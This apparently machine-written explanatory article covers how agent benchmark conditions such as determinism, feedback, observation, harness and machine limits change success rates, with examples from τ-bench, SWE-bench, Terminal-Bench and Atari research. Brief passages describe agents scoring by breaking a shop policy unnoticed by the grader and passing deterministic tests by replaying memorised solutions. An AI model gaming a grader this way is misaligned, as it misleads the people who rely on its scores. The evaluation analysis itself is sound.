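# Stating the conditions of agent evaluations: determinism, feedback and observation

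## What an agent evaluation measures and what its conditions are

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI system carries out tasks. The system receives a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or changing a customer's booking, and works towards it over several steps by running commands, opening web pages or calling other software. A grader then checks whether the system achieved the goal. The results from many tasks give a success rate, usually a single percentage, which a buyer may well read as a measure of how much to rely on the system.

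The agent under test consists of a large language model, which produces text, and a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness passes observations to the model, executes the actions the model writes and manages its context (the text the model has in front of it at any moment). Some authors call the harness a "scaffold". The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as files, websites, tools, a simulated customer, a game or a robot's surroundings. In the terminology of *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent runs from many benchmarks, the environment defines which states, actions and observations are available. The same goal can therefore be much harder to pursue in one environment than in another.

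### The loop and the grade

At each step the environment is in some state, such as the current contents of a reservations database. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation, which may show all of the new state, part of it or only an error code. The agent adds the observation to its history and uses that history to choose its next action. This repeats until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps or time. A run is one attempt at one task, from its starting state to its end.

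Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the loop with three probability functions:

- The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- The observation function O(o | s, a) gives the probability that the agent sees o.
- The policy π(a | h) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a after history h.

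The policy is part of the agent. The test designer chooses the environment's transition and observation functions, sometimes without realizing that there is a choice.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has customer-service agents handle requests at an imaginary airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, and it can read or change the airline's database only by calling tools. Each tool is an ordinary Python function, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. The customer's replies, however, vary between runs because the second model samples its wording at random. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, and checks whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. A run scores 1 if both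 checks pass and 0 otherwise.

Grading the final state guards against an agent that merely claims success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. State checks have gaps too, and whether a run counts as a success always depends on the grader. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1. An agent can also fail a task despite getting the customer a better result. Anthropic describes a run on the successor benchmark, τ2-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 did this by finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and failed the task as written.

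A question-and-answer test has no such loop. In GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), the model reads a question and writes an answer, and the grader compares the answer with a key. The model may answer the same question differently on two occasions because it samples its words, but nothing outside the model can make a right answer wrong. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing a car under various driving conditions. The analogy fits because an agent's score depends on its environment as well as on the agent itself. An action changes the state in which every later action takes place, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the run, though feedback during the run can let the agent notice and repair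 it in time.

### Success rate as a function of agent, tasks and conditions

For a single task, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define the success probability as the average grade over all the runs that a fixed agent would produce, in a fixed environment setup and with a fixed grader. Averaging that probability over the tasks in a test gives the success rate. Written out with everything it depends on, it is

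success rate = S(agent, task set, conditions)

where a condition is any feature of the test, other than the task's goal and the agent, that can change the rate. Time limits are conditions, and so is the chance that a tool call fails. A change in any one of the three arguments can move the number while the other two stay put.

The task set is the most familiar of these conditions. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the test, the success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the proportions are swapped, the rate rises to 0.65, even though the agent has not changed.

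The agent also varies with its harness, so a report that gives only the model's name does not identify the agent tested. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the harness changed but the model did not. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. The work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from public leaderboards and company reports, which do not control for everything else. Still, the 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points that separated six leading models in the standardised harness.

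*WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the effect of one condition, the environment, by comparing the same agents on the same tasks in two settings. One contained the records of a whole simulated company, and the other was built around the task. Pass rates were higher in the task-specific environment for seven of the eight tasks. Most of the difference seems to have come from searching. In the full company, 175 checks of individual grading criteria failed because the agent never reached the evidence it needed, compared with 63 in the smaller environment. Agents that did find the evidence passed about equally often, 84.2% of the time in the full company and 82.7% in the task-specific version. Because there were only eight tasks, the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere.

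Published scores seldom give all three arguments: the agent, the task set and the environment's conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs many models through common harnesses, has a typical entry for the airline half of τ-bench: HAL Generalist Agent, Claude Opus 4.1, 54.0%, at a cost of $180.49. The entry gives the harness and the model, which together make up the agent, and the accompanying text gives the task set, 50 airline tasks. The entry omits whether a tool call could fail at random and how much of the database the agent could see. In this case, a reader can find both with some effort in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

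In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on one benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on question-and-answer or simple coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight specified the exact software image of its test environment. The averages are rough because one auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and they are weak evidence about later reports of results because the sample only includes papers that introduce benchmarks. The checklist covers the environment's image, the list of tools and the step limit, but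 not whether the same action always has the same effect or which parts of the state the agent can observe. A paper could therefore earn full marks even if readers had to run the software to learn either.

Two surveys hold that an agent's score depends on more than the model. *Terminal Agents* (2026), which covers agents that work through a command line, treats scores as the joint product of the model, the task set and choices about observation, execution, retries, memory and runtime. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), which covers harness design, holds that a benchmark score can be interpreted only together with the runtime configuration that produced it.

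### Counting repeated runs

An agent can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt, so a success rate also needs a rule for counting repeated runs. Three are in common use:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks.

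The usual estimator for pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100. They point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle who knows the tests pick the best of the k attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where people need the same good result every time.

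Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and sees c successes. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Take a task that an agent solves in 8 of 10 runs, and let k = 2. Ten runs make 45 different pairs. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 = 44/45, or about 98%. In 28 of the pairs both runs succeeded, so pass^2 = 28/45, or about 62%. The plain success rate, pass@1, is 80%. All three figures describe the same ten runs. (Simply squaring 0.8 gives 64%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, because it in effect lets a run pair up with itself.)

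Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, has to be computed for each task before averaging over tasks. Computing it from the overall success rate makes an agent look less consistent than it is. In the τ-bench experiments of 2024, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%, whereas raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives only 2%. The measured pass^8 is higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time, which raises the average.

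The appropriate measure depends on the consequences of a failed run. A programmer can throw away 99 bad programs and keep the one that passes the tests, but an airline cannot throw away a first attempt in which the agent cancels the wrong ticket. For such work, pass@1 and pass^k are the relevant measures of reliability.

Repeating an evaluation does not make its result independent of the conditions. In τ-bench, the database functions and the customer's instructions are identical in every run, and only the sampled wording of the two models varies. A high pass^8 would therefore be good evidence that the agent handles varied wording, but no evidence of how it handles random tool failures, because the tools never fail at random. Milletarì and Kundu likewise say that how far their statistics apply in production depends on how closely the benchmark reflects production conditions.

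### One flight rebooking, tested in two ways

An example task for an agent is to move a passenger to a later flight on the same day. The agent needs ten tool calls: find the passenger's profile, open the reservation, read the fare rules, search for later flights, check the seats, price the change, hold a seat, charge the difference, reissue the ticket and send a confirmation.

In one version of the test, the evaluator restores the same copy of the database before every run, and only the agent changes it during the run. The tools show everything relevant to the task, including every free seat and fare rule. An invalid call returns a clear error, for example that the ticket must be reissued before the confirmation can be sent.

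The other version has the same goal and the same agent but uses a live reservation system. Other customers are buying seats, so a seat that was free at the agent's fifth call may be gone by its seventh. Calls sometimes time out, and the agent cannot tell from the timeout whether the payment went through. Some fare rules are not in any record the agent can open, so it discovers them only when the system rejects a change.

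The frozen database is a reasonable choice because it is inexpensive to run, cannot affect real passengers, and makes grading simple. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final database could be correct, which let them replace human judgement with a direct comparison. On a live system, the correct final state would depend on which seats were left.

Tests of this kind differ in determinism, feedback and observation. Determinism is whether the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. Feedback is whether the agent learns the effects of its actions during the run and may change the rest of its plan. Observation is how much of the state that matters to the task the agent can see. The rebooking versions differ most plainly in determinism and observation, but the ambiguous timeouts also weaken the feedback. An evaluator could weaken it further by making the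 agent write out all ten calls before it sees the result of any.

Suppose an airline reads a success rate from the frozen test and is considering using the agent on the live system. It knows the agent and the task set, but it still needs to know how much and in which direction the score would change with the conditions, and whether the published figure is at least an upper limit on what to expect.

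## Deterministic and stochastic: why runs of the same task differ

The airline's frozen database is a deterministic environment, and its live reservation system is a stochastic one.

Whether an environment is deterministic or stochastic depends on its transition function, P(s′ | s, a). In a deterministic environment, every action in every state leads to one next state with probability 1. In a stochastic environment, at least one action in at least one state can lead to several next states. For an environment to count as deterministic, Li and colleagues also require that the same action in the same state always earn the same reward. One of their examples of a stochastic environment is Frozen Lake, a small grid game with slippery ice, where an agent that tries to move right sometimes slides into a different neighbouring square.

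Whether an environment meets this definition depends on what counts as its state. Other customers' purchases look random in the agent's log, but a complete record of everyone using the system would account for each of them. If the state is defined broadly enough, nearly all software is deterministic. For an evaluation, a practical choice is to count only what the evaluator restores before each run. The environment is then deterministic for that evaluation if restoring this state and repeating the same actions always leads to the same states.

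### What else makes runs differ

Runs of one task can end differently even in a deterministic environment. Four other causes are common:

- **The model's sampling and inference.** The model samples its words, and the computers that run it add small numerical differences. Both affect which action the agent chooses. Neither changes what that action does.
- **The test equipment.** A machine with little memory may kill a program that a larger machine would finish.
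- **The draw of starting states.** An evaluator may begin each run with a different seat map. Every run can then unfold deterministically from its own starting point.
- **Change over time.** The airline may redesign its website between one month's test and the next.

Li and colleagues class live websites as nondeterministic because nobody can model their transitions. That is reasonable for sorting environments, but it groups randomness with change, and the two affect a score differently. Repeating the test often enough averages out random timeouts, but not the effect of a redesigned checkout page, because every run before the redesign uses the old page and every run after it uses the new one. A hundred runs in one week would give a precise score only for that week's version of the website.

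Determinism is separate from correctness. A fare tool that always returns $120 for a $150 ticket is deterministic and wrong. A tool that times out at random but otherwise returns the right fare is stochastic and correct. Repeating a test exposes the random timeouts because the runs differ, but it doesn't expose the wrong fare because every run returns the same one.

### Seeds and simulated users

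Test environments often use a random number generator with a fixed seed, which makes them harder to classify as deterministic or stochastic. The generator computes each number from the previous one by a fixed rule, starting from a number called the seed. If a version of Frozen Lake restarts from the same seed before every run, the same moves always produce the same slips. This version is deterministic because the generator's current number is part of the state that the evaluator restores.

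An agent meeting this game for the first time could not tell. It cannot see the generator, so each slip is as much of a surprise as it would be on truly random ice. The difference appears over repeated runs. With a fixed seed, a developer could tune the agent to the particular slips that always occur, and ten successful runs would show only that the agent can handle one sequence of bad luck. If the evaluator uses a new seed for each run, the results cover many such sequences. "Seeded" is therefore an incomplete description unless the evaluator also says whether the seed changes between runs. (Even a fixed seed fails to make the environment deterministic if several programs draw numbers from the generator at once, because the order in which they draw may vary.)

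The other hard case is a user played by a language model, as in τ-bench. This model is part of the environment, since the agent acts on it by sending messages. Because its replies vary, the environment is stochastic, even though the database tools are deterministic. Replacing the model with a scripted user who always answers the same message in the same words would make the environment deterministic. Setting the model to always choose its most likely words may not, since experiments on language models show that this often fails to produce identical text.

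### The replay test

An evaluator can find out how much of the variation comes from the environment by taking the model out of the loop:

1. Save a copy of the starting state. Let the agent do one run, and log every action, every observation and the state after each step.
2. Restore the saved copy and check that it matches the original.
3. Send the logged actions to the environment again, in the same order and with the same pauses between them, without calling the model.
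4. After each action, compare the new state and observation with the logged ones. Ignore fields that cannot affect the task, such as the time stamp on a log entry.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, and note the step at which any replay first departs from the log.

The model takes no part in the replays, so it cannot cause a mismatch. The evaluator can separate the remaining causes by varying the machine and the time of the replays. Mismatches between back-to-back replays on one machine point to randomness in the environment. If those replays match but a different machine gives another result, the equipment is the likely cause. If replays reproduce the log at first but fail to some weeks later, something has changed in the meantime.

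To isolate the agent's own randomness, the evaluator gives the model the same logged history repeatedly and asks for the next action each time. Since the history is fixed, any variation in the answers comes from the model or the system that runs it.

A handful of matching replays is weak evidence of determinism. Suppose a fault appears in one replay in 20. Ten replays will then all match with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and that probability falls below 5% only after 59 replays. The test also covers only the states that the logged run passed through. An agent that takes another route may reach a tool that fails at random, so it makes sense to replay several different runs, including failed ones. Most of this testing is impractical on a live booking system, because every replay would charge a real card.

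A failed replay does not mean that the agent would have failed. Suppose 3 of 20 replays of a successful rebooking fail because the call to hold the seat times out. The replayed actions are fixed, so this 15% failure rate comes from the environment alone, but an agent that notices the timeout could try again.

### How much agents vary on the same task

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest published measurement of run-to-run variation in agent tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub in which the agent's repair is checked by unit tests. It combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Temperature controls how freely a model chooses among likely next words. At 0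 it should always choose the most likely one.

Most published scores rest on a single run through the tasks. In this experiment, the gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points between single runs could be luck. Run-to-run variation was still small compared with the effect of the harness. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other.

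Temperature 0 did not make the results repeatable. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0 in the R2E-Gym harness, scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to the systems that run the models, where rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. A tiny numerical difference can change which word the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between sweeps in any configuration, and it lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler harness. Setting the temperature to 0 for reproducibility may therefore weaken the agent without making its results more repeatable.

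A small difference between runs can grow, as it did when two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 tried to add a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. The runs produced identical text for 93 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and succeeded. The runs diverged before either agent had called a tool, so the environment cannot have caused the initial difference. Such early splits were typical. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0.

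This variation is uneven across tasks, which the averages don't show. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Over five runs, it would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, about 37% only some of the time and about 47% never. Devstral-2 in its better harness was steadier, but its score still fell from 63.5% (pass@1) to 49.1% (pass^5) when all five runs had to succeed.

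These were mid-sized models with openly available weights. The strongest agents of late 2026 are far more capable, but their results still vary between runs. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. They excluded runs that had failed for infrastructure reasons, such as a dead test container. The grader did not cause the differences either. When they ran it five times on the same saved output, it gave the same verdict each time for all 108 tasks in the wider study.

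Sediqin and colleagues also compared five agents on 50 of the tasks, sorting each result into pass, partial credit or fail. Results changed category between runs on 18% of the tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46% for Sonnet 4.6, with Claude Opus 5 and two others in between. Sonnet's figure needs care because its results changed category on only 25.3% of tasks in the separate 87-task experiment, which used the same settings. Sediqin and colleagues report both figures and point out that a verdict based on five runs is itself a sample.

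The average score hardly changed, because repeat runs tended to go worse on tasks recorded as passes and better on tasks recorded as failures, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is expected when luck partly determines which tasks an agent passes on a given day. A benchmark score can therefore be quite stable even when the set of passed tasks changes between runs, which matters to a customer who has one particular task.

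### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

Scores from repeated runs vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and the agent does not always do equally well on the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose to separate them with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether a measurement is dependable. It is

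ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. An ICC of 1 means that each task always has the same outcome. An ICC near 0 means that knowing the task tells one almost nothing about the result.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, GAIA (research questions that require several tools) and FRAMES (questions whose answers are spread across several documents). On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search got 6.6% right, with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 with web search got 44.2% right, with an ICC of 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent.

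The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Mustahsan and colleagues' figures imply a variance between runs of the same question of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied more. GPT-5 had a higher ICC because it found some questions easy and others nearly impossible, which made its variance between questions 0.160, compared with 0.019 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed almost every question, so its results differed little between questions. The ICC is best read alongside the success rate and the variance within each task, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting. On FRAMES, both the ICC and the variance between runs show that GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o with search, although it answered more questions correctly (77% against 64%).

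An ICC also does not show where the inconsistency comes from. These agents searched the live web, any query that took over 120 seconds counted as wrong, and another language model judged the answers. Variation from all three goes into σ_w².

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the causes of variation between runs one at a time. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. At baseline, GPT-5 in the Agent S3 harness solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but about 36% in all ten.

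The first experiment used three smaller models, made as deterministic as possible with temperature 0 and an inference method whose results do not depend on how the server groups its requests. The share of tasks solved in all three of three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. If the agent and the environment had both been fully deterministic, every run of a task would have ended the same way, and pass^3 would have equalled pass@1. Pass^3 remained well below pass@1 for all three models (18.0% against 25.9% for OpenCUA, for example), so something still varied between runs. One plausible cause is a window that takes a moment longer to open and so changes the screenshot. The experiment does not isolate this cause, but a replay test would.

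The next experiment changed only the look of the starting environment. When two of the three runs used these altered versions, pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5's drop from 45.4% to 41.6% was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's score barely changed. These changes count as part of the draw of starting states, because each action still had the same effect.

Vague instructions mattered more than either. An agent may interpret an ambiguous request differently from run to run, while the grader accepts only one interpretation. Rewriting the instructions to make the success criteria explicit raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. That gain is probably overstated, because the rewriters worked from the grading scripts, which a real user would not have. Still, part of the apparent randomness in an agent's results comes from flaws in the task.

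### Memory limits, time limits and the machine

The computer that runs a benchmark is the easiest cause of differences between runs to overlook, because people tend to think of a benchmark as only a set of tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

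The cause was the way the two systems enforced memory limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated space with its own files and share of the machine. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it temporarily.

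Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Without a limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under strict enforcement, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Fewer errors explain only part of the gain. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the agents had begun to solve tasks in ways that the smaller machines did not permit.

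In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of standard data-science packages. This works if the container has enough memory, but with too little, it crashes during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Which model looks better may therefore depend on how much memory the machine provides.

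The same command in the same state produces a working installation on one machine and a dead container on the other, so the two machines have different transition functions. Each machine might still be deterministic. When a container is close to its memory limit, however, a brief spike in memory use can kill it in one run but not in another, which makes the environment stochastic. Equipment can therefore cause results to differ between machines or between runs on the same machine, and a single score does not distinguish these effects.

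The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also mentions that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this. It advises treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points with scepticism until the configurations are known to match.

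Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks, some of which had given inconsistent results, and removed eight. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are model refusals or answers that exceed the model's output limit.

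The version number now shows whether results are comparable. A change in the first number means that evaluators must run the agents again, for instance because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means that they need only regrade the old runs, and a change in the third means that the old results still stand. Scores from version 3 and version 4 therefore do not measure the same thing. The eight-hour limit has a drawback, because an agent that needs seven hours passes the test but would fail for a company that stops waiting after one hour.

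Better equipment settings have not made the agents consistent. Sediqin and colleagues also examined five runs per task from five agents on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, again leaving out infrastructure failures. Each agent had mixed results, passing some runs and failing others, on between 27% and 42% of the tasks. Of Claude Fable 5.1's 43 recorded passes, 21 did not hold in all five runs. The comparison between agents is rough because the runs came from public submissions, whose settings the researchers did not control.

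### Memorised Atari games and sticky actions

A fully deterministic test would spare evaluators the nuisance of this variation, but an agent could then get a high score by replaying a recorded sequence of actions, since the same actions would always lead to the same result. Researchers working with video games encountered this problem long before language-model agents existed.

The Arcade Learning Environment gives AI researchers access to dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console with no source of random numbers. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that each game in the research version began in the same state, and the player's actions determined everything that followed. An algorithm could therefore search for a good sequence of joystick movements, memorise it and replay it without looking at the screen, and the resulting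 score would be weak evidence that it had learned to play.

The remedy was sticky actions, which make the environment ignore the agent's new choice with some probability at each step and repeat the previous action. Researchers usually set the probability to 0.25. A memorised sequence soon stops matching the game. If it contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. A player who watches the screen can see that a jump came late and adjust. Varying only the starting position would be a weaker fix, because an algorithm could memorise a separate sequence for each of 30 possible openings.

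Sticky actions hurt some algorithms more than others. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), which used them in all its experiments, reports that in earlier work they drastically affected an algorithm that exploited determinism but did not hurt those that had learned more robust behaviour, such as DQN, a well-known method based on neural networks. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, they typically lowered scores but seemed to raise those of one algorithm, Rainbow, on *Space Invaders*. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without them.

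In other cases the comparison between methods changed sharply. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested two exploration methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where the player avoids traps and carries keys through a series of rooms. Without sticky actions, the two methods did equally well. With sticky actions, and with curiosity as the only reward, BYOL-Explore immediately stopped making progress, while BYOL-Hindsight discovered most of the rooms. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the difference with sticky actions was large.

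*Montezuma's Revenge* led to a dispute over whether an agent may learn in a deterministic environment if it is tested in a stochastic one. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) described an algorithm with two phases. The first phase exploits determinism by keeping an archive of the places the algorithm has reached, restoring a saved state of the game to return to a promising one, and exploring from there. The second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best sequences of actions under random disturbances, so that it can cope with a stochastic game. The algorithm averaged over 43,000 points without any knowledge specific to the game. By comparison, *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had reported 11,618 for a method that played with sticky actions throughout.

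Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that their announcement set off a debate about whether researchers should allow such resets. They openly assume that a test must be stochastic but that training need not be. Engineers often have a simulator they can reset, in robotics for example, and it would be odd to forbid its use. But comparing this approach with methods that never had the option of restoring a saved game means comparing methods trained under different conditions. Both points seem right, and researchers can reconcile them by stating the training conditions separately from the test conditions.

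Sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 are now the recommended setting for Atari research, although some researchers report results both with and without them. Evaluations of language-model agents have no equally settled convention. Their environments are often deterministic by design, as the tools in τ-bench are, and solutions to public tasks can end up in a model's training data. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because solutions had become public. An agent that had only memorised the commands that solve a task would get a perfect pass^k on it in a deterministic container, because the same commands work every time.

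## Single-shot plans, feedback and replanning

A single-shot, or open-loop, agent commits to its whole plan or answer before it sees any result. An agent that replays memorised commands is one example. A closed-loop agent receives feedback during the run and may replan, changing its remaining actions in response. In the notation of Li and colleagues, an open-loop agent's policy is π(a | o_0) rather than π(a | h), because it chooses every action from the initial observation o_0 alone.

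An agent rebooking the passenger single-shot would write all ten calls straight after reading the request. It could not name the new flight, because it would not yet have searched for one. It could instead write "hold the first seat that the search returns", which makes the plan a small program. The program could also include branches, such as trying the next flight if the first is full. But it can react to results only in ways that the agent foresaw, so the run fails if the airline rejects the change for a reason that no branch covers.

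An agent that knows exactly how a deterministic environment works can, in principle, compute every result in advance, so it doesn't need feedback. Feedback becomes useful when chance affects the results, when the agent cannot see part of the state, or when the agent makes mistakes. Real agents make mistakes in every kind of environment, so feedback can raise their scores even on the frozen database.

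### Five meanings of "with feedback"

A report that describes a test as "with feedback" could mean any of five things. In the rebooking task they would be:

- The output of a step. The search returns a list of later flights, and the agent picks one from it.
- An error message. The system refuses to send the confirmation because the agent has not reissued the ticket. A bare error code would show only that something was wrong. If the agent rebooks the wrong passenger, every call succeeds and there is no error at all.
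- A verdict from the grader. After the last call, the grader compares the database with the correct one and tells the agent whether they match. The agent now learns that something is wrong even though no call failed.
- Permission to revise the plan. On finding that the 3 p.m. flight is full, the agent may look for another one instead of carrying on with the calls it had planned.
- Permission to reset. The evaluator restores the original database and the agent starts again from the first call, with the mistaken charge and the wrong ticket erased.

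A test can give an agent information, such as outputs, error messages and verdicts, and can let it use that information by revising its plan or resetting. Almost any combination of these is possible. For example, an agent that sees every output but must stick to its original calls can detect a failure but cannot repair it. If an agent may reset but never gets a verdict, it cannot tell when a reset is needed.

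The word "retry" can mean either repeating a failed step or repeating the whole task after a reset. On a live reservation system, repeating a flight search is harmless, but repeating a charge after a timeout may bill the customer twice unless the payment system recognises duplicate requests. Repeating the whole task from its original state is impossible, because other customers have bought seats in the meantime.

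How safe it is to retry an action depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that the agent can later restore everything about the state that matters to the task. Releasing a held seat undoes the hold for free, and a refund undoes a charge, perhaps for a fee. But the agent cannot recover a passenger's old seat once someone else has bought it. Feedback after an irreversible mistake may explain the failure but comes too late to prevent it.

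### Retries with and without a grader

Users benefit from a high pass@k only if each run can start from a fresh copy of the environment and there is a way to identify a successful run. Without a way to identify one, the user has to pick one of the k results at random. If c of them are correct, the pick is correct with probability c/k, which averages out to pass@1. The agent that solved a task in 8 of 10 runs had a pass@2 of 98%, but a user who ran it twice and picked a result at random would get a correct one only 80% of the time.

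Many real checkers are better than choosing a result at random but worse than the grader. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of independent attempts and retries from a fresh state until a checker accepts its result. The checker accepts every correct result and 30% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 0.6 probability of producing a correct result that is accepted, and a 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 probability of producing a wrong one that is accepted. The share of accepted results that are correct is therefore 0.6 / 0.72, or about 83%, however many attempts the agent is allowed. Pass@5 for the same agent is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. The 16-point gap comes from wrong results that the checker accepts but the grader would reject.

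Good checks are most common in programming, where tests can run automatically. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) examined how much of several coding agents' success came simply from having such tests. They used a version of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in which each problem comes with example tests that an agent can run before submitting its program. These tests are only a partial check, since a program may pass them and still be wrong.

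Kapoor and colleagues built three deliberately simple agents. "Retry" called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts so that later ones would differ more. "Escalation" began with a small, cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure. With GPT-4, retry solved 92.0% of the problems and warming 93.2%. Warming did about as well as the best of three published agents, which used more elaborate methods such as debugging the program, exploring alternative solutions or having the model reflect on its errors. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

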